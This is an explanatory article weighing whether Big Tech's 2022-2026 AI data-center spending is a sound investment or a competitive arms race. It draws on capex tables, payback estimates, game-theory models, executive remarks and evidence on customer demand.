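# Big Tech's AI data-center spending: rational bet or fear-driven arms race?

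## How much is being spent, and how much revenue would repay it?

A data center is a building full of computers that people use over the internet. The companies that run the largest fleets of data centers are called hyperscalers. The term usually covers Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Their yearly spending on buildings and equipment has risen about fivefold since 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the increase has gone to computing for artificial intelligence.

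One common explanation for the spending is that the companies expect AI services to earn the money back with a profit. Another is that each company fears being short of capacity when its rivals are not. Both can be true, since the spending can make sense for each company and still waste money overall. Either way, it helps to know first how much they are spending and what would count as success.

Much of the money buys servers with AI chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. The rest pays for networks, buildings and power equipment. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. A company spreads the cost over the years it expects the asset to be useful, deducting part of it from profit each year as depreciation. For example, $60 billion of servers with a six-year life add $10 billion a year in depreciation. Alphabet generally assumes a six-year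 life for servers and networking gear, which took about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The other 35% went to data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years, according to earnings-call remarks collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Because costs are spread out this way, profits can look healthy while cash is running down. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, reflects the spending immediately. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

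### The totals

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles five firms' capex into a consistent series, using company filings and forecasts.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
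| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| **Five firms** | **155** | **150** | **226** | **381** | **755** |

(Microsoft and Oracle close their books in mid-year, so their columns through 2025 do not match calendar years. Microsoft gives no annual forecast in its filings, and its 2026 figure comes from analysts.)

The forecasts in the last column date from the first half of 2026. By the end of October, Fitzgerald's tally of company guidance was about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is $720 billion to $740 billion, up from $690 billion for the same four firms in the earlier forecasts. The earlier $755 billion total also includes Oracle.

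No company has published a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars. Wachter and Wachter use signed contracts and lease commitments to estimate that the five will spend $1.09 trillion. Higher figures in the press usually cover more companies. For instance, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that covers nine companies, four of them Chinese.

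Capital spending by the five firms equals about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, up from 0.6% in 2022 and well above the roughly 1.5% that telecoms investment reached in the late 1990s. This ratio compares the firms' worldwide spending with US output alone. Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US real GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI investment. The bond manager PIMCO estimated that such investment contributed roughly half a percentage point to growth in the first half of 2025. However, Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected little net effect on GDP growth in 2026.

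### Cahn's estimate of the revenue needed

The best-known attempt to turn capex into a revenue target comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It began in September 2023, when Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, worked forward from Nvidia's run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

1. Nvidia was on course to sell GPUs at a rate of about $50 billion a year.
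2. Chips are about half the cost of a data center, so double that: $100 billion.
3. Whoever sells the final AI product needs a margin, which Cahn set at 50%. Only half of each dollar of revenue is then available to pay for computing, so double again: $200 billion.

The multiplier has stayed at four ever since, so the required revenue has grown with Nvidia's sales, to $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), published in July 2026, raises it to $1.5 trillion, which implies Nvidia data-center sales of about $375 billion a year by the end of 2026. That assumes some growth, since *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia data-center revenue of $75.2 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, or about $300 billion a year. Cahn also reaches $1.5 trillion more directly, by doubling the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters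 expect hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026.

The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's capex has to bring in from end customers over the whole life of the equipment. Cahn's $3 trillion figure is the sum of these requirements for everything the industry has built since ChatGPT. Fernholz (2026) wrongly described the July post's $1.5 trillion as infrastructure spending for 2026, which would be about twice the capex that Cahn started from. Two years earlier, a Tom's Hardware headline wrongly presented the $600 billion as a yearly requirement. The revenue gap is the required revenue minus the AI revenue that companies earn. Cahn put that gap at $125 billion in 2023, using deliberately generous guesses about revenue, and at $500 billion in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*.

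Cahn's revenue requirement can be read as a yearly figure once spending has held steady for as long as the equipment lasts. Suppose the hyperscalers spend $750 billion in one year on equipment that lasts five years. Under Cahn's rule, that equipment must bring in $1.5 trillion over its life, or $300 billion a year. If they spend the same amount every year, the requirement rises to $600 billion in year two, when they have two years' worth of equipment to pay for. By year five, it reaches $1.5 trillion a year and stays there for as long as the spending continues.

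That final figure stays the same however long the equipment is assumed to last. If it lasts six years, each year's purchases need $250 billion in annual revenue, but six years' purchases are in use at once, so the total is $1.5 trillion a year. A longer life gives the industry more time to reach that total, which is one reason the dispute over how long AI chips last matters so much.

### How well the rule holds up

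Cahn calls this napkin math, and three of its simplifications deserve a check.

The calculation ignores the time value of money. Five payments of $300 billion, one at the end of each year, add up to $1.5 trillion, but at a 10% discount rate they are worth only about $1.14 trillion on the day the company buys the equipment. That is still more than the $750 billion spent, but the difference has to cover all other costs.

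The single 50% margin is a weaker assumption. In the 2023 version, the margin went to the end user of the chips, and Cahn noted that cloud vendors would need their own on top. The 2026 version has the hyperscaler and the AI product company share the same 50%. If each needed a 50% margin, $750 billion of capex would require $3 trillion in revenue. The 2023 version also included electricity in the cost of the data center, but the 2026 version doubles chip sales to get capex, so the power bill now has to come out of the margin. Some sellers have no margin yet. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, each lost more than $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in 2025.

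The remaining simplification makes the target too high. The $750 billion is close to the companies' entire capex, which also buys warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. If the roughly $150 billion that the five firms spent in 2023 is a fair measure of their ordinary spending, subtracting it lowers the required revenue from $1.5 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Estimating from Nvidia's sales avoids this problem but leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves. Cahn expects that estimate to fall further short as those chips spread and memory prices rise.

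Economists would set the test up differently. In each year,

*revenue ≥ operating costs + depreciation + cost of capital*

where the cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require on the money still tied up in the equipment. Wachter and Wachter use the same idea in their model, in which firms invest until an extra dollar of capital is expected to earn exactly its required return plus depreciation.

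In the example's steady state, with $750 billion of new equipment every year and five vintages in use, depreciation is $750 billion a year. The equipment has a book value of $2.25 trillion at the start of each year, because the newest vintage is valued at its full price and the older ones at $600 billion, $450 billion, $300 billion and $150 billion. A 10% return on that value requires another $225 billion. Out of $1.5 trillion in revenue, $525 billion is left for electricity, staff, model development and tax. Cahn's rule therefore implies that the whole chain, from data center to chatbot, can run on about 35 cents of each dollar of revenue. That is possible for mature software, but it is an open question for AI.

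Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms are investing sensibly and infer that they must believe productivity in the AI sector has jumped by a factor of about 2.7, enough on its own to add about five percentage points to US GDP by 2030. This is a useful estimate of the productivity gain needed to justify the spending. It cannot show that the spending is sensible, because the model assumes it is, and a company buying chips out of fear would produce the same capex figures.

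### What other analysts get

The fullest public version of the discounted test is *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings. They estimate that six firms, the five above plus SpaceX, have put about $1.2 trillion into AI since 2024, far more than they have earned from it so far. The firms would need $2.4 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. That is two to three dollars of revenue for each dollar spent, so Cahn's factor of two is at the low end of this more careful calculation. With forecast spending through 2030 included, the firms would need $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years.

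Bernstein and Cummings acknowledge that these results depend on choices about discount rates, taxes and the timing of revenue, but other analysts who made their own choices have reached similar figures. In October 2026 the two economists discussed a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, in which independent estimates ranged from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue *a year* by 2030, five to six times the present level. Goldman Sachs's baseline model, which Wang and Chen cite, has AI capex reaching about $1.6 trillion a year in 2031. Doubling that, as Cahn's rule does, gives a similar figure of $3.2 trillion.

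The consultancy Bain & Company puts the revenue needed much higher, at $6 trillion a year by 2031. McGeever (2026), in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, reported that Bain expects the uses of AI it can identify today to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, leaving at least $4.2 trillion to come from new products, robotics, autonomous systems and the like. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that higher productivity alone will not justify the investment.

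Bain's $6 trillion figure is the annual revenue that could fund the whole industry's projected computing investment. It is not a sales forecast, nor quite a payback estimate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, reported that spending is heading toward $1.5 trillion a year, so with $6 trillion in revenue the industry would be putting a quarter of its revenue back into equipment. That is a comfortable ratio for a company that wants to pay for its growth out of income. An industry could recover its costs on much less revenue, so the estimates around $3 trillion are the better guide to repayment.

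### The dispute at Goldman Sachs

Revenue on that scale depends on how much AI is worth to the people who use it. The investment bank Goldman Sachs examined this question in its June 2024 paper *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* At the time, the spending in question was about $1 trillion in capital spending over several years by technology firms, other corporations and utilities. The paper became famous for its skeptics, but it included both sides of the debate.

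Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected that only a quarter of the tasks exposed to AI would be worth automating within ten years, which is less than 5% of all tasks. He therefore forecast that AI would raise US productivity by 0.5% and GDP by 0.9% over the decade. Joseph Briggs, a senior economist at Goldman, expected AI eventually to automate 25% of all work tasks, raising productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% over ten years. BNN Bloomberg's *Experts disagree on whether AI will live up to its costs* (2024) reports both forecasts. The two economists disagreed mostly about cost. Briggs agreed that automating many exposed tasks was not cost-effective in 2024, but thought it would become so as prices fell. Acemoglu doubted that the technology would improve or get cheaper that quickly.

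With US GDP at about $31.5 trillion, Acemoglu's gain is worth roughly $280 billion a year and Briggs's about $1.9 trillion. If the industry needs $1.5 trillion a year, Acemoglu's gain would cover less than a fifth of it, and AI suppliers would have to collect nearly four-fifths of Briggs's. The comparison is rough because neither economist was estimating data-center owners' revenue, hyperscalers sell worldwide, and AI can also take revenue from existing software and advertising budgets. Still, even Briggs's optimistic 2024 forecast does not comfortably support 2026 spending.

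Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, criticized the spending from an investor's perspective, asking "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" (as quoted in MacroBusiness' *AI bear case*, 2024). He argued that earlier technology transitions had replaced expensive solutions with cheap ones, whereas AI was replacing low-wage work with very costly machinery. His team had found that AI could update the data in its company models faster than a person, but at six times the cost. He also thought AI was unfit for complex problems and did not expect that to change. His colleagues Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan disagreed, believing that AI could earn returns for companies other than chip makers even though no "killer application" had yet emerged, according to the paper's summary in beSpacific's *Goldman Sachs* (2024). Sheridan added that investors were rewarding only companies that could tie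 their AI spending to revenue.

Covello conceded in the June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that the technology's progress was incredible and that consumers had taken it up far faster than he expected. But he is "as or more skeptical" about the economics than before. Most consumers use free versions, so the revenue has to come from businesses, and most of those have yet to see a return, as he wrote in the research behind Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026). Chip makers are collecting the profits while their customers burn cash, a pattern he had not seen in 16 years of covering semiconductor stocks. For Covello, the investment case now depends on whether businesses make or save money by using AI.

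His colleague George Lee, who is far more hopeful about AI, accepts much of this. Lee expects total spending of $7 trillion to $8 trillion and thinks AI companies could capture one existing profit pool after another and still not earn an adequate return. The rest would have to come from economic activity that does not exist yet. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports a further Goldman analysis from September 2026, which found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was still below what they need to break even on capex, though the bank expects them to earn a return eventually.

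Covello also admits he was wrong to predict in 2024 that hyperscalers would cut their capex if their shares lagged the market for long enough. The shares did lag, but the companies raised capex. He attributes this to fear of missing out "at every level of the supply chain".

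## Would each company spend this much if its rivals did not?

In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), David Cahn used a thought experiment to separate belief in AI from fear of rivals. He asked readers to imagine that they knew AI would matter as much as the internet and that they controlled the only AI company in the world. He thinks they would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed, build power plants in the right places and change their designs as they learned. They would not commit to several years of construction at once, because new models and chips could make the buildings obsolete.

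So someone can believe in AI and still think that companies are building too fast. Cahn describes the dispute as one about speed. Strong believers have an extra reason to be patient, because rapid progress quickly makes equipment outdated. Once everyone has clusters of 100,000 chips, the owners of 25,000-chip clusters have to find another use for them.

Alphabet is behaving very differently from Cahn's lone company. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet started, according to the earnings-call remarks that Fitzgerald collected.

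How fast a company would build without rivals is a poor guide to how fast it should build, though. A monopolist can build slowly because its customers have nowhere else to go, and it may prefer to keep computing scarce and expensive. Some of the extra speed from competition is therefore good for customers. Cahn's example makes it plausible that rivalry speeds up construction, but it doesn't show how much of the extra speed is waste.

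### Four explanations for the pace

A company may be spending because it expects customers to use the new computing capacity at prices that cover its cost. In that case, it would build about as much even if its rivals did not expand.

The spending may also protect an existing business. The cloud market was worth about $250 billion when Cahn wrote, and a provider that ran short of AI capacity could lose customers for everything else it sells. Avoiding that loss is worth as much to the company as earning an equal profit, but the gains mostly cancel out across the industry, since a customer that Amazon keeps is one that Microsoft does not win. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think it most likely that switching costs will keep businesses with the established suppliers even when better alternatives appear. They add that a crash would not help newcomers much,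 because AI chips have short useful lives, unlike the long-lived assets that new firms could buy cheaply after the telecoms bust of 2001.

Alternatively, competition may push every company to spend too much. If a slightly better product takes most of the market, each company has a reason to outspend the others, and their spending partly cancels out. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) models AI developers this way and finds that, under a wide range of assumptions, they invest as much as they can finance and most do not earn it back. An *Economist* article, which The Nightly ran as *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, applies similar logic to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that beats the average human at most mental tasks. The first company to build AGI could earn so much that those who spend cautiously "may as well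 not bother to spend at all".

Finally, managers may misjudge the returns, copy each other, or enjoy running a bigger company at their shareholders' expense. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told the BBC in November 2025 that the boom had "elements of irrationality" (Goswami, 2026, *The AI Investment Cycle*).

### A two-firm example

An invented example helps to separate a contest from a project that pays. Two firms, A and B, each choose between restraint, which costs 50, and racing, which costs 150. If both restrain, each earns 150 in revenue. If only one races, it earns 270 and leaves 30 for the other. If both race, each earns G, which depends on how much the extra computing enlarges the market. After costs, the results are:

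| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 100, B 100 | A −20, B 120 |
| **A races** | A 120, B −20 | A G − 150, B G − 150 |

If B restrains, A makes 100 by restraining and 120 by racing, so A races. If B races, A loses 20 by restraining and makes G − 150 by racing, so racing is better for A when G is above 130. In that case A races whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race.

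Mutual restraint would have given each firm 100. Racing leaves them both worse off than that if G − 150 is less than 100, which means G below 250. Between 130 and 250 the firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma: each makes its best choice, and both end up worse off than if they had held back together. Above 250, the race makes them both richer. (Below 130 there is room for only one racer, and the other firm does better by staying small.)

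The firms may keep spending even at a loss. If G is 140, each firm loses 10 by spending but would lose 20 if it alone stopped. So an industry-wide loss doesn't prove that any firm has miscalculated.

From the outside, the race looks the same whether G is 200 or 300. Both firms spend 150, and both can truthfully claim that they cannot afford to stop. In either case, each firm would spend this much even if its rival did not, because a lone racer takes most of the market, so asking whether it would does not distinguish the two cases. Both firms would sign a binding agreement to slow down if G were 200 but would refuse if it were 300, so their willingness to sign is a better test. Real companies cannot run that test, since an agreement between rivals to limit capacity would almost certainly break US antitrust law.

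The remaining test is whether the market grows enough. Racing costs each firm an extra 100, so it pays for both only if each firm's revenue rises from 150 to at least 250. This is the earlier payback test applied to the whole industry. One company's sales growth cannot show that the industry passes, because those sales may have come from a rival.

Goswami argues that large firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because falling behind threatens their existence while investing too much only costs money. To include that threat in the example, suppose a firm that restrained alone earned nothing from AI and also lost 100 in profit from its older business. It would be down 150, the same as if it had raced and earned nothing, so it would race at any G above zero, however poor the returns.

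But "existential" is too strong for the hyperscalers. Goswami himself notes that they are profitable, diversified companies and do not face the same kind of danger as AI developers. A rival with much better AI could take search advertising from Alphabet or cloud contracts from Amazon, but those losses would be limited, so the companies should also limit what they spend to prevent them.

The example also has just one round, whereas real companies set and publish budgets every year, so in principle each could hold back for as long as the others did. That is hard to sustain when a rival can use the pause to buy up scarce land and power, as Cahn points out. And the example leaves out everyone except the two firms. If G is low because competition has driven prices down, some of what the firms lose goes to their customers. If the technology is dangerous, a bigger market can make things worse. *The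 AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race to build AGI when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving it has negative expected value.

### The BIS estimate

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has published an estimate of how much a race between firms might raise their spending. In *The AI investment race* (2026), BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul models the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Firms in the model invest too much because none of them accounts for how its own spending reduces the others' chances of winning.

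The simplest textbook contest gives a sense of how strong this effect can be. Suppose *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of total spending. A firm that spends *x* while the others spend *X* between them makes

*Vx / (x + X) − x*

Each firm keeps spending until one more dollar brings in only one dollar. If all the firms are alike, that happens when each spends *V(n − 1)/n²*, where *V* is the prize and *n* is the number of firms. Two firms together then spend half the prize and five firms spend 80% of it, although the prize would be just as large if each had spent a single dollar. Nearly all the spending in this textbook contest is waste. The BIS model differs because investment in AI also produces something useful, so firms invest too much in a worthwhile technology.

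In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, with numbers set from company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, meaning the level that is best for society as a whole rather than for shareholders. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract less additional use. If these ratios applied to the roughly $750 billion that the five hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $500 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second. The first figure would still be a large increase on what the same firms spent in 2025, but the second would be a cut of about a third.

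The estimate depends heavily on demand because cheaper computing has to find new uses. If it finds few, extra data centers mostly lower prices, but each firm still wants a larger share of the market. The model also assumes that a few winners will take most of that market. If many suppliers can stay profitable, coming fourth is not a disaster and firms have less reason to over-commit. In research published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra counted at least 14 companies competing in frontier AI models in October 2024. A few firms could still end up with most of the market, because young industries can have many competitors and few survivors. But cloud computing is a mature business and still supports three large providers.

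In passages quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul calls potential demand for AI "clearly vast" and accepts that it could justify a substantial expansion. The warning applies "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". The figure of 1.5 is an estimate of how much firms over-invest if they are in such a contest, so it is not evidence that they are in one.

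In June 2026 the BIS had already used the same model to study how the industry's finances change as firms commit more. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that the sector's total surplus shrinks as competition drives capex up, and could turn negative if AI disappoints. For that case, BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) assumes a 50% drop in productivity and a partial withdrawal of financing. It defines the surplus as revenue minus capex and debt service, which leaves out anything users gain beyond the price they pay. Society could therefore still benefit overall even if the surplus were negative and the industry lost money.

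### What executives have said

Pichai gave the best-known defense of the spending on Alphabet's earnings call of July 23, 2024. He told analysts that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much, and that the larger downside was not being at the front (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Alphabet's capex that quarter was $13 billion, almost double that of a year earlier (NZ Herald). Being "at the front" means being ahead of rivals, so the remark fits defense or a contest better than a project that would pay off whatever rivals did. Two years later, on the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) instead emphasized strong demand for AI infrastructure and products. The evidence of demand had improved by then, but Alphabet was also spending more than three times as much per quarter and needed a stronger justification than fear of falling behind.

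Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been more open about the possibility of waste. In a Bloomberg interview in July 2024, he said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding. He still considered their decisions rational, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. On the Access podcast of September 18, 2025, he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk if superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans, turned out to be possible (Fortune, 2025).

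Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives and *L* the amount Meta would lose by being unready. Risking $200 billion makes sense if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*) × $200 billion. If *p* is 10%, *L* has to be more than $1.8 trillion. Nobody knows *L*, and a large enough guess would justify any budget. Being ready is also worth less if every rival makes the same bet.

Zuckerberg had a reason to sound committed, since Meta was trying to recruit AI researchers with multimillion-dollar offers. But his admission that the industry may be overbuilding is more believable, because it was unlikely to help him justify the budget to investors. It is some of the best evidence that competition is one motive for the spending.

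In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he expected the industry to overbuild and looked forward to leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028, after prices had come down. In another interview with Patel that November, he stressed a flexible fleet that could run many kinds of work, and he wanted to avoid buying too much of one generation of chips. This is fairly close to how Cahn's lone company would behave, but one would also expect it from a large tenant, since tenants benefit when landlords build too much.

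Amazon's Andy Jassy gives the most straightforward business case. On the October 2026 earnings call, he described AI as a "once in a lifetime opportunity". In remarks that Fitzgerald reproduces, he granted that spreading the capex over 25 years might be more convenient, but said "that's not the world that we live in". Jassy was defending a plan to spend even more in 2027, so he naturally talked about customers. Yet rivals are part of the reason Amazon cannot spread out the cost. A sole supplier could make its customers wait, but Amazon's customers can go to Microsoft or Google.

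Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees buying too much computing as the frightening mistake. He told Patel in February 2026 that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing for a revenue forecast that came true even a year late. The warning serves Anthropic's interests, because its main rival, OpenAI, had announced much larger commitments, but the danger is real for any company that depends on outside money. A lab could be destroyed by overspending that Zuckerberg considers merely unfortunate. This supports Cahn's suggestion that hyperscalers may overbuild as a form of defense, because only companies that can survive large write-offs can keep competing.

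### Companies that held back

Apple's example suggests that a rich technology company can stay out of the race. Its capital expenditure was only about $13 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and in January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini models for Siri. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used companies' annual filings to rate how deeply they had adopted AI. They found that fewer than half a dozen firms, out of more than 500, account for the technology sector's surge in capex. Since 2023, Apple has been the only one of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies without their top score for adoption. But Apple mainly sells devices and has no large cloud business to defend, so its example is of limited use for predicting what would happen to Amazon if it dropped out.

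Microsoft's slowdown in early 2025 comes closer to a real test. In February, analysts at TD Cowen reported that the company had canceled some data-center leases, and in April it confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects. Later that year OpenAI, until then mainly a Microsoft customer, signed a supply contract with Oracle reportedly worth $300 billion. By October, Microsoft was telling investors that it would be short of capacity until at least mid-2026. Figures from Fitzgerald imply that its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was about 30% higher than a year earlier, a much smaller rise than at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta.

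In the two-firm example, a firm that holds back alone loses business and then raises its spending again, and Microsoft's experience partly fits. But Microsoft would have raised its spending whatever its rivals did if it had simply underestimated demand. It had also chosen not to depend too heavily on one customer, which may yet prove wise. Spending cuts don't always show restraint either, since Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

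### Whether shareholders can stop it

In theory, investors could make the companies hold back even though competition pushes them to spend. Many large funds own shares in all four companies, and an owner of both firms in the example would prefer that both hold back at any G below 250. Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*, considers shareholders the only group likely to restrain the spending.

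Selling the shares has not worked so far, as Covello conceded. Despite strong revenue growth, Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported record capex and negative free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026. But in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, Subhani (2026) thinks the companies are unlikely to give up.

Other shareholders can do little by voting at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. These shares give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Alphabet. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, yet together they plan to spend about $390 billion in 2026, compared with $330 billion to $350 billion for Meta and Alphabet. Founder control removes a possible check on spending, but it cannot be the main cause of the race.

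Investors have more influence when a company needs new money from them. Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reported in October that Meta was selling $35 billion of stock. The buyers cannot outvote Zuckerberg, but they can demand a lower price, which makes the next data center more expensive for Meta's existing owners, including him.

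## Is demand growing fast enough to justify the bet?

The race pays off for the hyperscalers as a group only if the market grows enough, and it is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon (2026) reported a 39.3% rise at AWS, the fastest in nearly five years, bringing its annual run rate to $184 billion.

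The companies could apparently have sold more computing capacity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Both executives were defending large budgets, but one of the biggest buyers gives a similar account. Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term computing in the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It told prospective shareholders that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals. Short-term rental often carries a premium, but paying it on that scale suggests Anthropic could not get enough cheaper capacity in time.

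Investment is growing faster than sales, though. AWS's quarterly capex doubled in a year to $51.1 billion, more than its $46 billion in revenue. Some mismatch is normal in a build-out, but it means sales have to keep growing fast. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. From today's run rate, that would take growth of 40% a year to get there in five years, or about 18% a year to get there in ten.

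Jassy also said, in remarks Fitzgerald quotes, that customers who spend on AI spend more on ordinary computing, storage and networking too. If so, part of the return on AI equipment comes from sales that companies don't label as AI.

### Counting each customer's dollar once

Revenue at the AI labs is growing even faster. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's amended prospectus (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

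OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from conflicting press reports. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, citing people familiar with the company's finances. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The reports may use different measures, since companies sometimes count signed contracts as recurring revenue before billing for them.

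Adding these figures to cloud revenue would count some of the same money twice. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays AWS $60 of that for computing, the two suppliers report a combined $160 in revenue, although the customer paid only $100. If Anthropic instead spends $130 on AWS computing and covers the shortfall with investors' money, AWS reports $130 in revenue, more than the customer paid. Cloud growth can therefore reflect a lab's fundraising as well as its sales.

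Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on November 19, 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) values the company at about 22 times its run rate. Investors pay that much only if they expect far higher revenue later, so the share price reflects expected demand and doesn't add to the evidence that customers are already paying.

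Customers pay the two labs $118 billion to $138 billion a year. That excludes AI services that the hyperscalers sell directly to other businesses and any improvement in their advertising. The five firms' capex from 2024 to 2026 totals roughly $910 billion more than it would have at their earlier level of about $150 billion a year. Under Cahn's rule, if the equipment bought with that extra money lasts five years, it needs to bring in about $365 billion a year. The labs' revenue would cover about a third of that.

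The forecast spending for 2027 would raise the requirement to about $740 billion. Revenue from final customers would have to double in a year to cover the same share of it. Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than that, at 47% in the latest quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's may not have grown since September.

### Are the customers making money?

Businesses will keep paying for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA at MIT, concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, the most widely quoted figure on this question. The paper was based on a review of more than 300 public AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences.

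The 95% figure referred to custom-built or specialized tools. About 60% of organizations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect. So a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes many that never ran one. General chatbots had spread much further, but the researchers thought they mostly helped individual workers and did little for profits. The sample was not representative, and NANDA develops technology for AI agents, the kind of product the report recommended. The report is reasonable evidence only that custom projects were hard to get working in early 2025.

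Better surveys appeared in early 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries by the accounting firm PwC, 30% said AI had raised revenue in the previous 12 months, 26% said it had cut costs, and 56% said it had done neither.

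Other researchers asked instead about returns on AI investments and got much more positive results. In a 2025 Wharton School survey of about 800 leaders of large US companies, roughly three-quarters reported a positive return. But a project can pay for itself and still be too small to change a whole company's productivity. Managers may also overrate projects they approved.

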